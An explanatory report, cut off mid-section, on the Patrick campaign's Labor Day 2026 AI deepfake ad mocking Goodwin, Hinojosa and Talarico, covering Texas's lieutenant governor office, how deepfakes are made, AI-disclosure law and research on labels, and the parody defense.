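# Dan Patrick's Labor Day 2026 AI Deepfake Ad Mocking Texas Democrats

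## The office, the candidates and what a deepfake is

Over Labor Day weekend in 2026, the campaign of Dan Patrick, the Republican lieutenant governor of Texas, posted a video in which AI-generated likenesses of three Democratic candidates spoil college football games. One of them was Patrick's opponent, Vikki Goodwin, who later filed a criminal complaint over the campaign's AI videos of her and beat him on November 3.

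The Labor Day ad is 50 seconds long and went up on the social network X on September 5, according to *Texas universities limit their brands in political ads* (2026), a Texas Tribune report reprinted by The Gilmer Mirror. It set off arguments about whether an AI imitation of an opponent counts as parody, whether Texas law forbids it, whether Republicans in particular had taken to such ads, and whether Patrick's side made it because the polls were tightening. To follow those arguments, readers need to know what office the two candidates were seeking and what "deepfake" means.

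### The office

Texans elect their lieutenant governor separately from the governor. In many other states the role is largely ceremonial, perhaps with a tie-breaking vote. But the Texas lieutenant governor presides over the state Senate and, according to Texapedia, an online reference on the state's government, sets up its committees, names their chairs, assigns each bill to a committee and recognizes members who want to speak in debate.

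The power to appoint committees helps the lieutenant governor control which bills pass. Under the Texas Constitution, no bill can become law until a committee has received it and acted on it, according to *How a bill becomes law* (2025), a guide from the House Research Organization, a research office of the Texas House. The Senate rules for the 2025 session, which Senator Hughes put forward in *S.R. No. 2*, direct the "President" (the lieutenant governor's title in the chamber) to appoint every standing committee when a regular session begins. A bill that the lieutenant governor dislikes can therefore go to a committee whose chair owes the post to the lieutenant governor. If the chair never takes it up, the bill dies there without any senator having to vote against it.

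Many House bills die in Senate committees. In the 2023 regular session, by the House Research Organization's count, Senate committees favorably reported 871 of the 1,593 bills the House had passed, or 55 percent, leaving 722 without a favorable report. House committees favorably reported 77 percent of the measures the Senate had passed. Some of the House bills probably arrived late or duplicated Senate ones, so the gap doesn't measure Patrick's power to block bills.

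The Gilmer Mirror notes that the office also gave Patrick significant influence over how much state money public universities receive, and that he had repeatedly threatened their funding while pressing them to drop policies he called "woke". The Labor Day ad is set at three of those universities.

A lieutenant governor cannot make the House agree to anything. The Texas Tribune (2025) reported that, according to Patrick's critics, his grip on the Senate could carry his priorities about halfway to the governor's desk. One of those priorities was a ban on products containing THC, the psychoactive element in marijuana, and its prospects in the House that spring were far from certain.

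The larger limit is that the office's biggest powers come from rules that the senators adopt for themselves. The constitution grants a few powers, but the chamber's 19-12 Republican majority could rewrite the rules that grant the rest before Goodwin gets to use them, according to Rivera-Ramos (2026), in *Vikki Goodwin's powers as Texas lieutenant governor, explained*. Within a week of losing, Patrick said he supported Republican senators who wanted to take powers away from his successor, according to Davies (2026), in *Dan Patrick backs stripping powers from incoming Democratic lieutenant governor*.

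### The candidates

Patrick came to politics from broadcasting. He covered sports and weather for television stations in Scranton, Washington and Houston in the 1970s and 1980s. In Houston he wore a large cowboy hat and painted himself blue on air for the Oilers, then the city's football team. In 1988 he bought a Houston-area radio station, where he hosted a conservative talk show and gave airtime to Rush Limbaugh before Limbaugh was famous. He joined the Texas Senate in 2007, won the first of three terms as lieutenant governor in 2014 and sought a fourth in 2026.

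Patrick has remained something of a showman in office. He once piled $1 million on a table to protest state spending. In early 2025 he took a video team into an Austin shop that had sold an $83.5 million winning lottery ticket through a courier service, and questioned the manager on camera. Days after the video came out, the head of the state lottery commission moved to ban couriers. Patrick described his approach to The Texas Tribune as "theatrics to tell a story", saying that most people pay no attention to the Capitol and a politician has to get their attention.

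That history makes a football-themed attack ad look less out of character for Patrick than it might for another 76-year-old politician. But the people shown in the Labor Day ad had no chance to answer, unlike the person he questioned in the lottery video.

Goodwin had a much lower profile. A native Texan, real estate broker and small business owner, she first ran for office in 2018, when she flipped a seat in the Texas House. She was still representing Austin there when she ran against Patrick. Her campaign focused on public schools, access to health care and affordability, and she attacked Patrick's long incumbency and his unpopular THC ban. San Angelo LIVE!'s *Vikki Goodwin Unseats Dan Patrick to Become Texas Lieutenant Governor* (2026), also reprinted from the Tribune, describes her as "vastly outspent" and says she introduced herself to voters at non-political gatherings around the state.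 Many Texans had probably never heard her speak when the ad appeared, which could have made it harder for them to tell an imitation from the original. Vasquez (2026) noted in *Goodwin leads Texas lieutenant governor race as early results come in* that no Democrat had won the office since 1994.

The other two people in the ad were James Talarico, the Democratic nominee for the U.S. Senate, and Gina Hinojosa, the Democratic nominee for governor. Talarico, a state representative with a background as a seminarian, defeated Ken Paxton, the state's Republican attorney general. Hinojosa also won in November and will succeed Greg Abbott, as Jones (2026) reported in *Republican lawmaker suggests Abbott strip governor's emergency powers before Hinojosa takes office*.

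### What counts as a deepfake

The word "deepfake" combines "deep learning", the branch of AI that trains many-layered neural networks, with "fake". It came into use around 2017, when a Reddit user with that name posted videos in which software had put celebrities' faces onto other people's bodies. People now use the word more broadly, and often loosely. In this report, a deepfake is AI-generated or AI-altered video, image or audio that shows a real person doing or saying something they didn't do or say.

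Under that definition, a deepfake must be made or altered with AI and show a real, identifiable person in an event that did not happen. It must also look or sound like a recording, which excludes drawings.

Citizens for Sanity, a group aligned with President Trump, ran ads against Talarico that are a clear example of deepfakes. In one, he seems to proclaim that Jesus was "a radical feminist" while a woman hurries children past him. PolitiFact said the ads show a lifelike Talarico in events that did not happen.

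An ad from the National Republican Senatorial Committee (NRSC), the campaign arm of Senate Republicans, is harder to classify. In March 2026 it released a video of nearly a minute and a half in which an AI-generated Talarico reads his old tweets aloud, according to the Washington Examiner's *Senate GOP uses James Talarico's words against him with deepfake attack ad* (2026). Talarico wrote the words but never recited them on camera, a distinction that Axios' *An explosion of AI deepfakes is redefining American elections* (2026) also draws. The invented performance makes the ad a deepfake. Whether it misleads anyone about his views is a separate question, and a defender of the ad would say it doesn't.

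Several things that turn up in the same conversations fall outside the definition:

- An edited real clip is not a deepfake, however unfair the editing. When Patrick first named Goodwin in an ad, in August, it appeared to use archival footage of her, The Gilmer Mirror reports. Real footage can mislead perfectly well by what it leaves out. One of Patrick's 2025 videos suggested that cannabis shops might not be checking customers' ages, and a shop then released security footage of its staff checking his.
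- A cartoon of a real person is not one either, even if AI drew it. Senator John Cornyn, who was fighting Paxton for the Republican Senate nomination, put out an AI-generated music video to the tune of "Love Shack" with an animated likeness of Paxton. The Daily Signal (2026), a conservative news site, discussed it in an article about "deepfake" technology, which shows how far the word stretches in ordinary use. The border is blurry, because an animation can get more and more lifelike until viewers take it for film.
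- An actor's impersonation involves no AI likeness at all. When Tina Fey played Sarah Palin on *Saturday Night Live* in 2008, viewers were watching Fey in a wig.
- AI-made scenery with no real person in it puts no words in anybody's mouth. Vinny Minchillo, a Republican admaker, told Shamy (2026), for *Inside the New AI Slop Era of Texas Politics*, that he had used AI for a transition between two shots. The simulated stadium in the Labor Day ad would also belong here if the campaign had left the candidates out of it.

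Minchillo also mentioned using AI to animate still images, which may or may not produce a deepfake. Making clouds drift behind a courthouse only animates the scenery, but making a candidate in a photograph roll her eyes shows her doing something she never did.

A video can be a deepfake whatever its maker's motive, even if it is labeled as AI-made and nobody believes it. Calling the Labor Day ad a deepfake therefore does not settle whether it was parody. It also does not settle whether the ad was legal, because the Texas statute that Goodwin invoked has a narrower definition that requires an intent to deceive.

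The ad meets the broad definition. It shows three real people at games in scenes that never took place. Leggio (2026) reported in *Vikki Goodwin files police complaint on Dan Patrick ads* that Goodwin swore in an affidavit that she did not do or say what the video showed. The Tribune had earlier written, a little more carefully, that the ad "appears to be" AI-generated. The San Antonio Current called it a deepfake outright.

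### How a campaign makes one

Someone making a deepfake first needs pictures of the target's face, preferably from several angles and in different light, so that the software can keep the face consistent when the head turns. Such pictures of a politician are easy to find because campaign photographs, interviews and recordings of legislative sessions are public.

The maker then uses a video model, a neural network that generates video from a written description and, usually, reference images. Most of these models work by diffusion. Engineers add random noise to real clips and train the network to predict the noise they added. To make a new clip, the program starts with pure noise and removes a little at each step, while the description and reference images guide the result. A prompt might describe the woman in the reference images writing on a notepad in the stands of a crowded stadium. The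 maker runs the model many times and discards most of the clips because a hand looks wrong or the face no longer matches the person's.

The voice can come from the same model, since some video models generate speech along with the picture. Otherwise the maker uses a voice-cloning program, which takes a recording of the target speaking, extracts the features that make the voice recognizable, and reads any script in that voice. Another program can adjust the lips to match the words. A campaign could also hire a mimic, or use a voice that is only roughly right and rely on the face for the likeness.

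The last stage is ordinary editing, in which someone picks the usable shots, cuts them together, adds crowd noise, music and captions, and puts the sponsor's name at the end. Short ads suit the technology well because no single shot has to look real for long. Fifty seconds divided among three candidates leaves about 17 seconds each, which an editor can split into even shorter shots.

(There is an older route, closer to the original Reddit videos, in which the maker films an actor and has software replace the face. It gives more control over gesture, but someone has to organize a shoot.)

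The best reported figure for production time comes from another Texas ad. During the Republican primary, Cornyn's side put out a deepfake of Congressman Wesley Hunt, a rival for the nomination, parading a tiny Pomeranian. Shamy reports that the consulting firm FP1 Strategies said its creative director, Trent Wisecup, produced the video in one day, and that it won four Reed Awards, a prize for political advertising. FP1 sells this kind of work, so it has good reason to advertise its speed. Wisecup said that the best AI work takes "old-fashioned elbow grease", so an amateur may need longer than a day.

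Shamy calls synthetic ads fast and inexpensive, and Republicans told Axios, for *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026), that such ads were cheaper and easier to make than traditional commercials. Neither article gives a dollar figure, but the claim is plausible, since a filmed version of the Labor Day ad would have needed three football crowds and three convincing lookalikes. The tools also kept improving through the campaign season, and KEYT, a California television station, reported that fake videos had become more convincing and easier to create than ever.

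It is not known which of these methods Patrick's campaign used. Neither the Tribune nor the Current named a video model, voice tool or outside firm in its report on the ad, and a video's length and look are not enough to identify them.

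## What the ad showed and whom it depicted

The best descriptions of the Labor Day ad come from two news reports published while the video was still online. The San Antonio Current covered it first, and the Tribune followed with a longer report, which The Gilmer Mirror reprinted. The two reports agree on the video's outline but include different details, so both are needed to reconstruct the scenes.

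Patrick posted the ad on a Saturday, as the college football season was starting. In the caption, he invited viewers to look at the "failed playbook Goodwin and her socialist squad have for Texas". "Squad" fits the football theme and is also the nickname of a group of left-wing Democrats in Congress. The scenes are jokes, but Patrick presented them in the caption as a preview of what the three Democrats would do in office.

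The ad's running insult is that the Democrats don't much like Texas. In every scene, one of them spoils something that the fans nearby love. All three candidates represented the Austin area in the Texas House, and Texas conservatives have long treated Austin as shorthand for liberal politics. Two scenes place the candidates in Lubbock and College Station, university towns in counties that vote Republican.

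### Goodwin at the Longhorns game

The video opens at a University of Texas at Austin Longhorns football game. An AI-generated Goodwin writes down ideas for new taxes. The Current lists a soda tax, a brisket tax, a happiness tax and a "nostalgia surcharge". The Gilmer Mirror mentions taxes on brisket and Longhorn merchandise. The merchandise tax may be a fifth idea or another name for the surcharge, since old team jerseys sell largely on nostalgia.

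The punchline is a pun on a Longhorn chant in which one side of the stadium shouts "Texas" and the other answers "Fight". As the crowd in the ad chants "Texas", the fake Goodwin says, "They should be chanting taxes instead!"

The joke repeats an old charge that Democrats will tax anything. Brisket ties it to Texas, where the slow-smoked beef is the centerpiece of barbecue. Low taxes are also part of how many Texans think of their state. Texas has no personal income tax, and in 2019 voters added a ban on one to the state constitution.

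Of the ad's three scenes, the one about taxes seems to have the least factual basis. Goodwin campaigned on more funding for public schools, higher teacher pay, an expansion of Medicaid (the public health insurance program for people with low incomes) and investment in water infrastructure, according to Macias (2026) in *Texas Democrats pick lieutenant governor nominee to challenge GOP incumbent Dan Patrick*. CBS News' *Texas Rep. Vikki Goodwin wins Democratic nomination for lieutenant governor* adds that she opposed the state's school voucher program, which puts public money toward private schooling. An opponent could fairly ask how she meant to pay for her proposals, but neither article lists a new tax among them, and neither the Current nor the Tribune connected the taxes in the ad to any bill she had filed or remark she had made.

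The invented taxes are not equally absurd, though. Nobody could collect a happiness tax. Philadelphia and several other American cities do have soda taxes, and Texas already charges its ordinary sales tax on soft drinks, restaurant brisket and T-shirts. A viewer could laugh off the happiness tax and still come away thinking that Goodwin wanted a new tax on soda. (She could not have imposed one by herself. Under the Texas Constitution, bills that raise revenue have to start in the House, and the governor can veto them.)

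### Hinojosa at Texas Tech

The second scene moves to Texas Tech University in Lubbock, home of the Red Raiders. The school's best-known figure is the Masked Rider, a student in a black mask and cape who gallops onto the field on a black horse before games. Fans greet one another and cheer the team with "Guns Up", a pistol-shaped hand sign made with the thumb up and the index finger out.

In the ad, an AI-generated Hinojosa demands a permit for the fans' finger guns, according to the Current. The Gilmer Mirror reports that she also demands one from the Masked Rider. The joke is that a Democratic governor would be so eager to control guns that she would regulate a gesture.

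The scene takes a position many Democrats hold, that Texans should need permits for real handguns, and exaggerates it until it is silly. Since 2021, Texas has let most people aged 21 or older carry a handgun in public without a permit. Most Democrats in the Texas House, where Hinojosa was then serving, voted against that change. Neither the Current nor the Tribune traced the scene to anything Hinojosa herself had said about guns, and it works as a joke about Democrats in general.

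The scene about permits for fingers is also the least likely to give a viewer a false belief about a specific policy, because no such permits exist. It might leave a vaguer impression that Hinojosa is hostile to gun owners, which Patrick's campaign could have argued in an ordinary ad using her voting record.

### Talarico at Texas A&M

The last scene takes place at a Texas A&M University game in College Station. An AI-generated Talarico eats tofu, sits while the fans around him stand, and asks why the "12th Man" has to be "so gendered".

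The 12th Man is A&M's name for its crowd. A football team has eleven players on the field, and the students are supposed to be the twelfth. The tradition dates to a game in January 1922, when injuries had left the Aggies short of substitutes and the coach called a student named E. King Gill down from the press box to put on a uniform. Gill never played, but he stood ready on the sideline until the end. A&M students now stand through the whole game to show that they are ready too, so the fake Talarico causes offense by sitting down, even before he speaks.

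A&M was a men's college in 1922, so the "man" in the name accurately described anyone the coach could have called on. The crowd has kept the name even though it has included women for decades. Someone could sincerely ask the deepfake Talarico's question, but there is no evidence that the real Talarico ever did.

This scene has more factual basis than the other two. In 2022 Talarico spoke in favor of eating less meat, an awkward position for a statewide candidate in the country's biggest cattle state. The ad presents him as a tofu eater at a football stadium. The word "gendered" also plays on his record. In 2021, while opposing a bill on transgender athletes, Talarico said in the Texas House that God is nonbinary, meaning neither male nor female, and Republicans repeated the remark throughout his Senate campaign.

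By September, viewers who followed the Senate race had probably seen harsher versions of this attack. *AI ads skewed Talarico's words and positions* (Tuquero, 2026) describes a Citizens for Sanity ad in which Talarico appears to wear a dress and sing about transgender children to the tune of "My Favorite Things". Another of the group's ads shows a mat reading "Everybody is welcome" being rolled out at the border. PolitiFact pointed out that Talarico had spoken of a welcome mat but had called for a lock on the door in the same sentence.

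The tofu joke similarly keeps the part of a real position that sounds worst and drops the rest. That makes it harder to dismiss than the happiness tax. A viewer who looked into it would find that Talarico had talked about eating less meat, and might then assume the line about the 12th Man was real too.

### The second ad

Goodwin's complaint was about more than the football video. Leggio reported that Patrick's campaign had released two ads with AI-generated videos of Goodwin, and *Criminal complaint filed against Texas Lt. Governor Dan Patrick* (Freemon and Dial, 2026) gives the same number. Patrick's spokesman, Allen Blakemore, did not dispute the number and referred to "these parodies".

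The post containing the second ad is gone, and the Tribune's coverage does not describe the ad or give its date. The ad's content is therefore unknown, and its date can only be narrowed down.

Patrick had been running ads made with AI since June, many of them aimed at Talarico, according to The Gilmer Mirror. If his August ad naming Goodwin used real archival footage, the second AI ad was most likely released between then and September 19, the day of the complaint. The Tribune's September 14 report discusses the August ad and the Labor Day ad but no other video of Goodwin, which is weak evidence that the second AI ad was released in the last few days of that period.

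Alternatively, the August footage may have been AI-altered, since the Tribune said only that it "appeared" to be archival, or an earlier ad may have shown Goodwin's face without naming her. The passages Leggio quotes from her affidavit don't settle the question, because they refer to "the video", as if there were only one. Any judgment about whether Patrick's ads of Goodwin were parody, or whether they were legal, applies only to the Labor Day ad.

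### From posting to removal

The Labor Day ad was on Patrick's X account for about two weeks. The main dates in September 2026 are these:

- **September 5:** Patrick posts the ad on X.
- **September 8:** Goodwin answers in a Facebook video, accusing Patrick of using AI to put words in her mouth.
- **September 9:** The Current publishes what appears to be the first news report on the ad, after interviewing Goodwin by phone.
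- **September 14:** The Tribune publishes Priest (2026), in *Texas college football brands used in Dan Patrick’s AI campaign ad*, which is mostly about the universities' trademarks.
- **September 19:** Goodwin files the complaint with the Travis County Sheriff's Office. Both ads are still public.
- **September 20:** The ads disappear from Patrick's X account, according to Goodwin's communications director, Sophia Mirto.
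- **September 21:** Leggio reports the complaint and confirms that the videos are gone. By now the story has reached the national press, because Leggio quotes a statement that Blakemore gave to the New York Times.
- **September 22:** Fox 4, a Dallas television station, covers the complaint, and so does the Current, in Koithan (2026), in *Candidate Vikki Goodwin reports Lt. Gov. Dan Patrick to law enforcement*.

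The exact day of removal comes only from Mirto, who worked for Patrick's opponent. Leggio's report independently shows that the posts were gone by September 21, so the date is uncertain by at most a day. The reason for the removal is less clear. It came a day after the complaint, which suggests a connection, but Blakemore defended the ads in a published statement and gave no reason for taking them down.

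The Current says that Patrick posted the football video on his "social media accounts", but Leggio's report of the deletion covers only X. It is unclear whether, or for how long, copies stayed up on his other accounts after September 20.

The original post is gone, so several details of the ad can't be determined without a saved copy. The news reports quote only a few lines from the 50-second video, perhaps 15 seconds of speech. They don't say how closely the voices matched the candidates' own, or whether anything on screen, such as a caption or an exaggerated face, marked the scenes as a joke. The Gilmer Mirror reports that the ad named Patrick's campaign as its sponsor and did not mention AI.

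### How many people saw it

The only audience figure comes from The Gilmer Mirror, which reported more than 907,000 views as of Friday, September 11, six days after Patrick posted the ad. The ad stayed up for about nine more days, so the final count was certainly higher, but nobody seems to have recorded it. Posts on X usually get most of their views early, but this one may have been an exception because the Tribune's report and Goodwin's complaint gave people new reasons to look it up.

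X's view count is also a rough measure of how many Texans watched the ad. X counts a view whenever a logged-in user sees a post, even if they scroll past without playing the video, and it can count the same person more than once. It does not separate Texans from people elsewhere. Texas has more than 18 million registered voters, so even if each of the 907,000 views had come from a different Texas voter, the ad would have reached about 5 percent of them in its first week. The true share was probably much smaller.

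However, the figure leaves out Patrick's other accounts, any copies other users posted, and everyone who saw clips on the news. Tuquero wrote that the Citizens for Sanity ad with the singing Talarico had millions of views. The Labor Day ad got a lot of attention for a video about a lieutenant governor's race, but it was not the most widely seen deepfake of the Texas campaign.

The Current and the Tribune describe the ad only as something Patrick posted. Neither reported that it ran on television or that his campaign paid to promote it online, though a reporter could easily miss paid promotion. The campaign could have afforded it, since The Texas Tribune (2026) reported in May that Patrick had more than $30 million on hand. Texas candidates have to disclose their spending, but their reports list payments to firms and vendors, and one payment to a media consultant can cover many ads. The filings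 might therefore show a large purchase of airtime in early September, but they probably wouldn't show what this one video cost.

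## Whether the ad said it was made with AI

The Labor Day ad named its sponsor but apparently carried no notice that its footage was AI-generated. The best evidence for both points is a sentence in The Gilmer Mirror's reprint of the Tribune report. No news report establishes whether X added its own notice.

### Kinds of disclosure

An AI disclosure is a notice that someone used AI to make or alter an ad's content. It can appear in the ad itself or be added by the platform. Texans saw several kinds during the 2026 campaign, and some were much easier to miss than others.

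- **An on-screen label** stays in the picture while the fake footage plays, so even someone who watches for three seconds has a chance of seeing it. The NRSC's video of Talarico reading his old tweets had a "disclosure watermark", according to a note on X that The Dallas Express quotes.
- **An end-card disclaimer** comes in the last seconds, as text or speech. Kat Wall, a Republican candidate for the Texas House, ended a video that mocked her opponent with a narrator calling it "a parody using AI video tools". Anyone who had scrolled on by then missed it.
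- **A platform tag** sits outside the video, on the page or in the app. The Texas Tribune, which reviewed five months of Facebook and YouTube ads before the March primary, found YouTube's "Altered or synthetic content" tag on a video that showed Donald Trump and the Dallas congresswoman Jasmine Crockett as babies. If someone downloads a video and posts it elsewhere, the tag usually stays behind.

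A campaign can also disclose AI in the text of its post, which costs nothing and leaves the video untouched.

The "paid for by" line doesn't disclose the use of AI. Texas law generally requires campaign ads to name whoever paid for them, which helps viewers see that a video of Goodwin came from her opponent. But opponents also use real footage, as Patrick appears to have done in his August ad about Goodwin, and the same sponsor line would have suited either ad.

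### The evidence about this ad

The Tribune's sentence addresses the question directly. Priest would also have had little reason to hedge that the video "appears to be" AI-generated if it had carried a clear AI label. The San Antonio Current, which described the ad five days earlier, doesn't mention a label, but that is weaker evidence than a direct statement.

The campaign's defense also suggests that the video did not tell viewers it was AI-made. Blakemore, Patrick's spokesman, called the ads an obvious parody that no reasonable person could misread. A disclosure would have been easy to bring up, but he did not mention one in the statement Leggio quotes.

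Even so, a reporter whose story was mainly about trademarks could conceivably have missed a small disclaimer at the end of the Labor Day ad. In January 2026 Ken Paxton released an AI video of his primary opponent, John Cornyn, dancing with Crockett. Dallas Observer's *AI Jasmine Crockett Two-Steps With John Cornyn* describes that video's disclaimer as tiny white text in the final seconds and easy to miss.

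Paxton's video carried a barely legible disclaimer that its clips were artificial, though no Texas law required one. The video hardly needed it. The Tribune noted the dancers' unnatural movements and the faceless people behind them, and the Observer doubted that anyone could mistake the scenes for real. Patrick's campaign seems not to have told viewers that its ad was made with AI.

The post's text had no AI disclosure. Nothing in the caption, as the Tribune printed it, concerns how the campaign made the video.

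The platform, X, relies heavily on community notes, which volunteers write and which appear under a post only after raters who usually disagree with one another find them helpful. The note on the NRSC's Talarico video stated that the footage was a deepfake, the quotations were genuine and the voice was synthetic. An "experimental AI contributor" had proposed the note, so it carried its own disclaimer. Neither the Current nor the Tribune mentions a note on Patrick's post, but one could have appeared after the Tribune's September 14 report and disappeared with the post on September 20.

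A saved copy of the video would show whether it contained a label. Checking for a platform tag would require a screenshot of the post, preferably from its last days online. Some AI tools also hide a watermark in their output that only software can detect. Such a watermark could help an investigator establish which tool the campaign used, but viewers could not have learned from it that the ad was made with AI.

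All of this concerns the football video. There is no evidence either way about a label on the second AI ad of Goodwin.

### What Texas required, and the bill that would have changed it

Texas did not require campaigns to disclose AI in political ads. The state's 2019 law bans some deepfakes shortly before an election but does not create a general duty to label them. There was no federal duty either. The Federal Election Commission declined in 2024 to start writing rules on AI ads, according to Digital Watch's *Deepfakes in campaign ads expose limits of Texas election law*. The commission regulates campaigns for Congress and the presidency, so a race for lieutenant governor would have been outside its authority.

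The Texas House had voted for a disclosure rule, HB 366, in 2025. Dade Phelan, a Beaumont Republican and former House speaker, wrote the bill after winning a bitter primary runoff the year before by 366 votes. During the debate, he told members that a deceptive ad could change 366 votes "very easily". The Texas Tribune (2025) reported his broader argument that the technology was getting better and cheaper by the day and that voters needed to know what was real. FOX 4's *Political ad transparency bill passes Texas House* quotes him worrying about people who refuse to believe something genuine because they have seen so many fakes.

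The bill would have required a notice on political ads that showed an officeholder or candidate saying or doing something they never said or did. The notice had to state that the image, audio or video "did not occur in reality", according to the Texas Legislature's *Bill Analysis*. The Texas Ethics Commission, which enforces the state's campaign finance rules, would have chosen the font, size and color, so a campaign could not have used text too small to read. Breaking the rule would have been a Class A misdemeanor, punishable by up to a year in jail, a fine of up to $4,000, or both.

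Critics objected most to the penalty. Hardline conservatives argued that the state would be policing speech and might jail people over silly memes. Rep. Andy Hopper, a Republican from Decatur, said voters were informed and already had places to talk, and that government should not act as a "nanny state police force", KRGV reported.

The fear about memes was overstated for ordinary people. The Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 366* applied only to officeholders, candidates and political committees, and only if they spent more than $100 on political advertising in a reporting period. It would not have covered a voter at home who made a rude video of Patrick. According to Texas Policy Research, legislators also added protection in committee for companies that merely carry other people's ads.

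A harder objection is that candidates have free-speech rights too, and a compulsory notice can ruin a joke. In October 2024 a federal judge blocked most of a California law on election deepfakes that allowed satire only with a label. The label had to be as large as the biggest text in the video, and the man who sued said it would have filled his whole screen. HB 366 left the size to the commission, so it might have avoided that problem, but someone would probably still have challenged it in court.

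The House passed the bill 102-40 on April 30, 2025. The Senate received it the same day, with about a month left in the session, but never sent it to a committee. BillTrack50, a legislation tracker, lists no later action.

If the bill had become law, it would have taken effect on September 1, 2025, a year before the Labor Day ad, and would almost certainly have covered it. Patrick was both an officeholder and a candidate, and his campaign had tens of millions of dollars. Posting on X is free, but the $100 threshold applied to a campaign's total spending on advertising, not the cost of one ad.

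Patrick does not appear to have explained publicly why HB 366 was never assigned to a committee. He had the power to block the bill because he assigns bills to committees, and he may have done so to keep his own options open. There are several other possible reasons. The bill reached the Senate late, and its opponents came from the right of Patrick's own party. Patrick was also on bad terms with Phelan, partly because Phelan's House had impeached Paxton in 2023, so a Phelan bill might have struggled in the Senate whatever it was about.

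Patrick's record on deepfakes doesn't show a simple preference either. In 2024, he asked the Legislature to address deepfakes that simulate child pornography, according to the Current. Digital Watch reports that both chambers passed versions of legislation on political deepfakes in the last session, though none became law. This suggests that Patrick, who leads the Senate, was not blocking the whole subject. Digital Watch does not say whether the Senate's version included a disclosure rule.

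Patrick had also complained about manipulated media when it hurt an ally. In a 2025 state Senate race, the Republican candidate Leigh Wambsganss said a website had published an altered photo that gave her a necklace with an upside-down cross. Patrick, who supported her, accused a rival Republican of "evil campaign tactics". A Dallas Morning News (2025) editorial cited the episode as a consequence of failing to pass a disclosure law. But HB 366 might not have applied to the photo, since it did not cover websites run by people outside a campaign or political committee.

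On August 1, 2026, neighboring Louisiana went further than Texas and began requiring groups that release political ads made with AI to disclose that they used it, according to *Effective August 1st, creators of Louisiana political ads must provide disclosure* (Gallinaro, 2026). Patrick posted his ad five weeks later. Rules like Louisiana's don't settle disputes over parody. In New York, Democrats asked election officials to investigate a Republican campaign for governor over an AI ad that allegedly lacked the required label, and the Republican called it satire, according to Axios' *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you*.

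### What the platforms required

The large platforms have their own AI rules, and the strictest apply to paid advertising. Since January 2024, Meta has required anyone buying a political ad on Facebook or Instagram to disclose realistic footage or audio that shows a real person saying or doing something they did not. Google has a similar rule for election ads, including those on YouTube. As far as anyone has reported, Patrick posted the Labor Day ad without paying to promote it, so those rules would not have applied.

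Meta and YouTube also have rules for unpaid uploads. Both companies announced policies in early 2024 that require users to disclose realistic AI video, which the platform then tags. YouTube exempts clearly unrealistic content, such as animation. A video of a lifelike Goodwin in a football stadium would probably have needed the tag, although a campaign could have argued that the happiness tax made it clearly unrealistic.

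X has had a looser rule, which has not required every user to label AI video. Its synthetic media policy, which dates from its time as Twitter, has barred deceptive media likely to cause harm and let the company label or remove it, but has allowed for satire. Platforms often revise such rules, so the terms may have changed by September 2026. Under the older terms, Patrick could post the video on X without a label unless the company judged it deceptive and harmful.

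If Patrick also posted a copy on Facebook, it may have carried a tag there that the X post lacked.

### Whether a label would have made a difference

Campaigns have a practical reason to leave labels off. In 2024 Scott Babwah Brennen and colleagues at New York University's Center on Technology Policy showed more than 1,000 people ads from fictional candidates, some with an AI disclaimer and some without. Viewers rated candidates whose ads carried the disclaimer as less trustworthy and less appealing. On attack ads, the label hurt the candidate who ran the ad but did little else to help the person under attack. A line of small print would probably have changed Texans' opinion of Patrick less, because they had known him for decades and the study's participants were rating strangers.

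Cornyn made the same point when he said that people who see a phony AI ad must think "the whole thing's phony, including the message". The Daily Caller News Foundation reported that on the same day his campaign released the AI video of Wesley Hunt and the Pomeranian without a disclaimer.

Political consultants are more likely to call an ad made entirely with AI ethical if the public is told about the AI. FiftyPlusOne, a site about polling, reports a survey on this question by the consultants' trade group, the American Association of Political Consultants. Among Republican consultants, 20 percent said making such an ad is ethical without disclosure, and 68 percent said it is ethical with disclosure. Among Democratic consultants, the figures were 11 and 56 percent.

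Labels may also protect viewers less than their supporters hope. In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (2026), Simon Clark and Stephan Lewandowsky ran three experiments with 175, 275 and 223 participants. People watched a deepfake of someone admitting to a crime or other wrongdoing, and some first got an explicit warning that the video was fake. Most of those warned still relied on the video when they judged the person, including people who said they believed the warning.

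The samples were small, and Clark and Lewandowsky could not rule out that their framing of the task affected the answers. Someone asked about guilt right after watching a confession may rely on it because they have little other evidence. Texas voters could look up Goodwin's platform, though probably few did after watching a 50-second joke about football.

*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Isabel Gallegos and colleagues, 2025) also found that labels made little difference, in an experiment that gave 1,601 Americans AI-written messages about public policies. The messages moved opinions by 9.74 percentage points on average. Telling readers that AI had written them made no significant difference, even though nearly all of them believed the label. This is less troubling for written arguments than for fake footage, because an argument for a policy can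 be sound whoever wrote it. Footage of a candidate proposing a brisket tax is supposed to be evidence that she proposed one, so viewers who know it is fake ought to give it no weight as evidence.

Cailin O'Connor, a philosopher at the University of California, Irvine, told Axios that people who see a public figure do something bad in an ad might still feel negatively about them after recognizing the ad as synthetic. That is an expert's opinion, but it fits what Clark and Lewandowsky found.

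No experiment seems to have tested the Labor Day ad itself, with or without a label. A clear notice would most likely have helped people who mistook the scenes for real footage, and made less difference to those who already saw them as a joke.

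## Parody or deception: the campaign's defense and its critics

Patrick's spokesman, Allen Blakemore, did not rely on a label because he held that viewers could see for themselves what the ads were. As Leggio reported, he called them "an obvious parody" meant as entertainment and said that "no reasonable person could view it any other way". Spelled out, his argument is roughly this:

1. The scenes are absurd.
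2. No reasonable viewer would take scenes that absurd for real footage.
3. The material is therefore parody, and it deceives no one.

Goodwin told the San Antonio Current that ads like Patrick's make it hard for viewers to tell fact from fiction, and she swore in her affidavit that he meant to deceive Texans. The Current also wrote that Patrick was using the technology to "trick voters". But neither the Current nor the Tribune reported finding anyone who had believed the scenes.

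The first premise mostly holds for the football video. Whitford (2026), in *Texas Lt. Gov. Features 3 Texas Universities in AI-Generated Political Ad*, describes another line, in which the fake Talarico wonders whether anyone asked for the 12th Man's pronouns. A campaign trying to pass off fake footage as real would be unlikely to include that line or the permit for finger guns. The premise is weakest for the soda tax, which isn't absurd. Blakemore also applied the phrase "obvious parody" to the second AI ad of Goodwin, but the ad's content is unknown.

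The ad also fits the usual meaning of parody, an imitation that mocks its subject and that its maker expects the audience to recognize as unreal. *Generative Propaganda*, a 2025 study of how political campaigns use AI, separates "soft fakes", which are humorous or flattering, from deepfakes in a narrower sense, which are serious portrayals of things that never happened. The Labor Day ad would be a soft fake under this distinction, which supports Blakemore.

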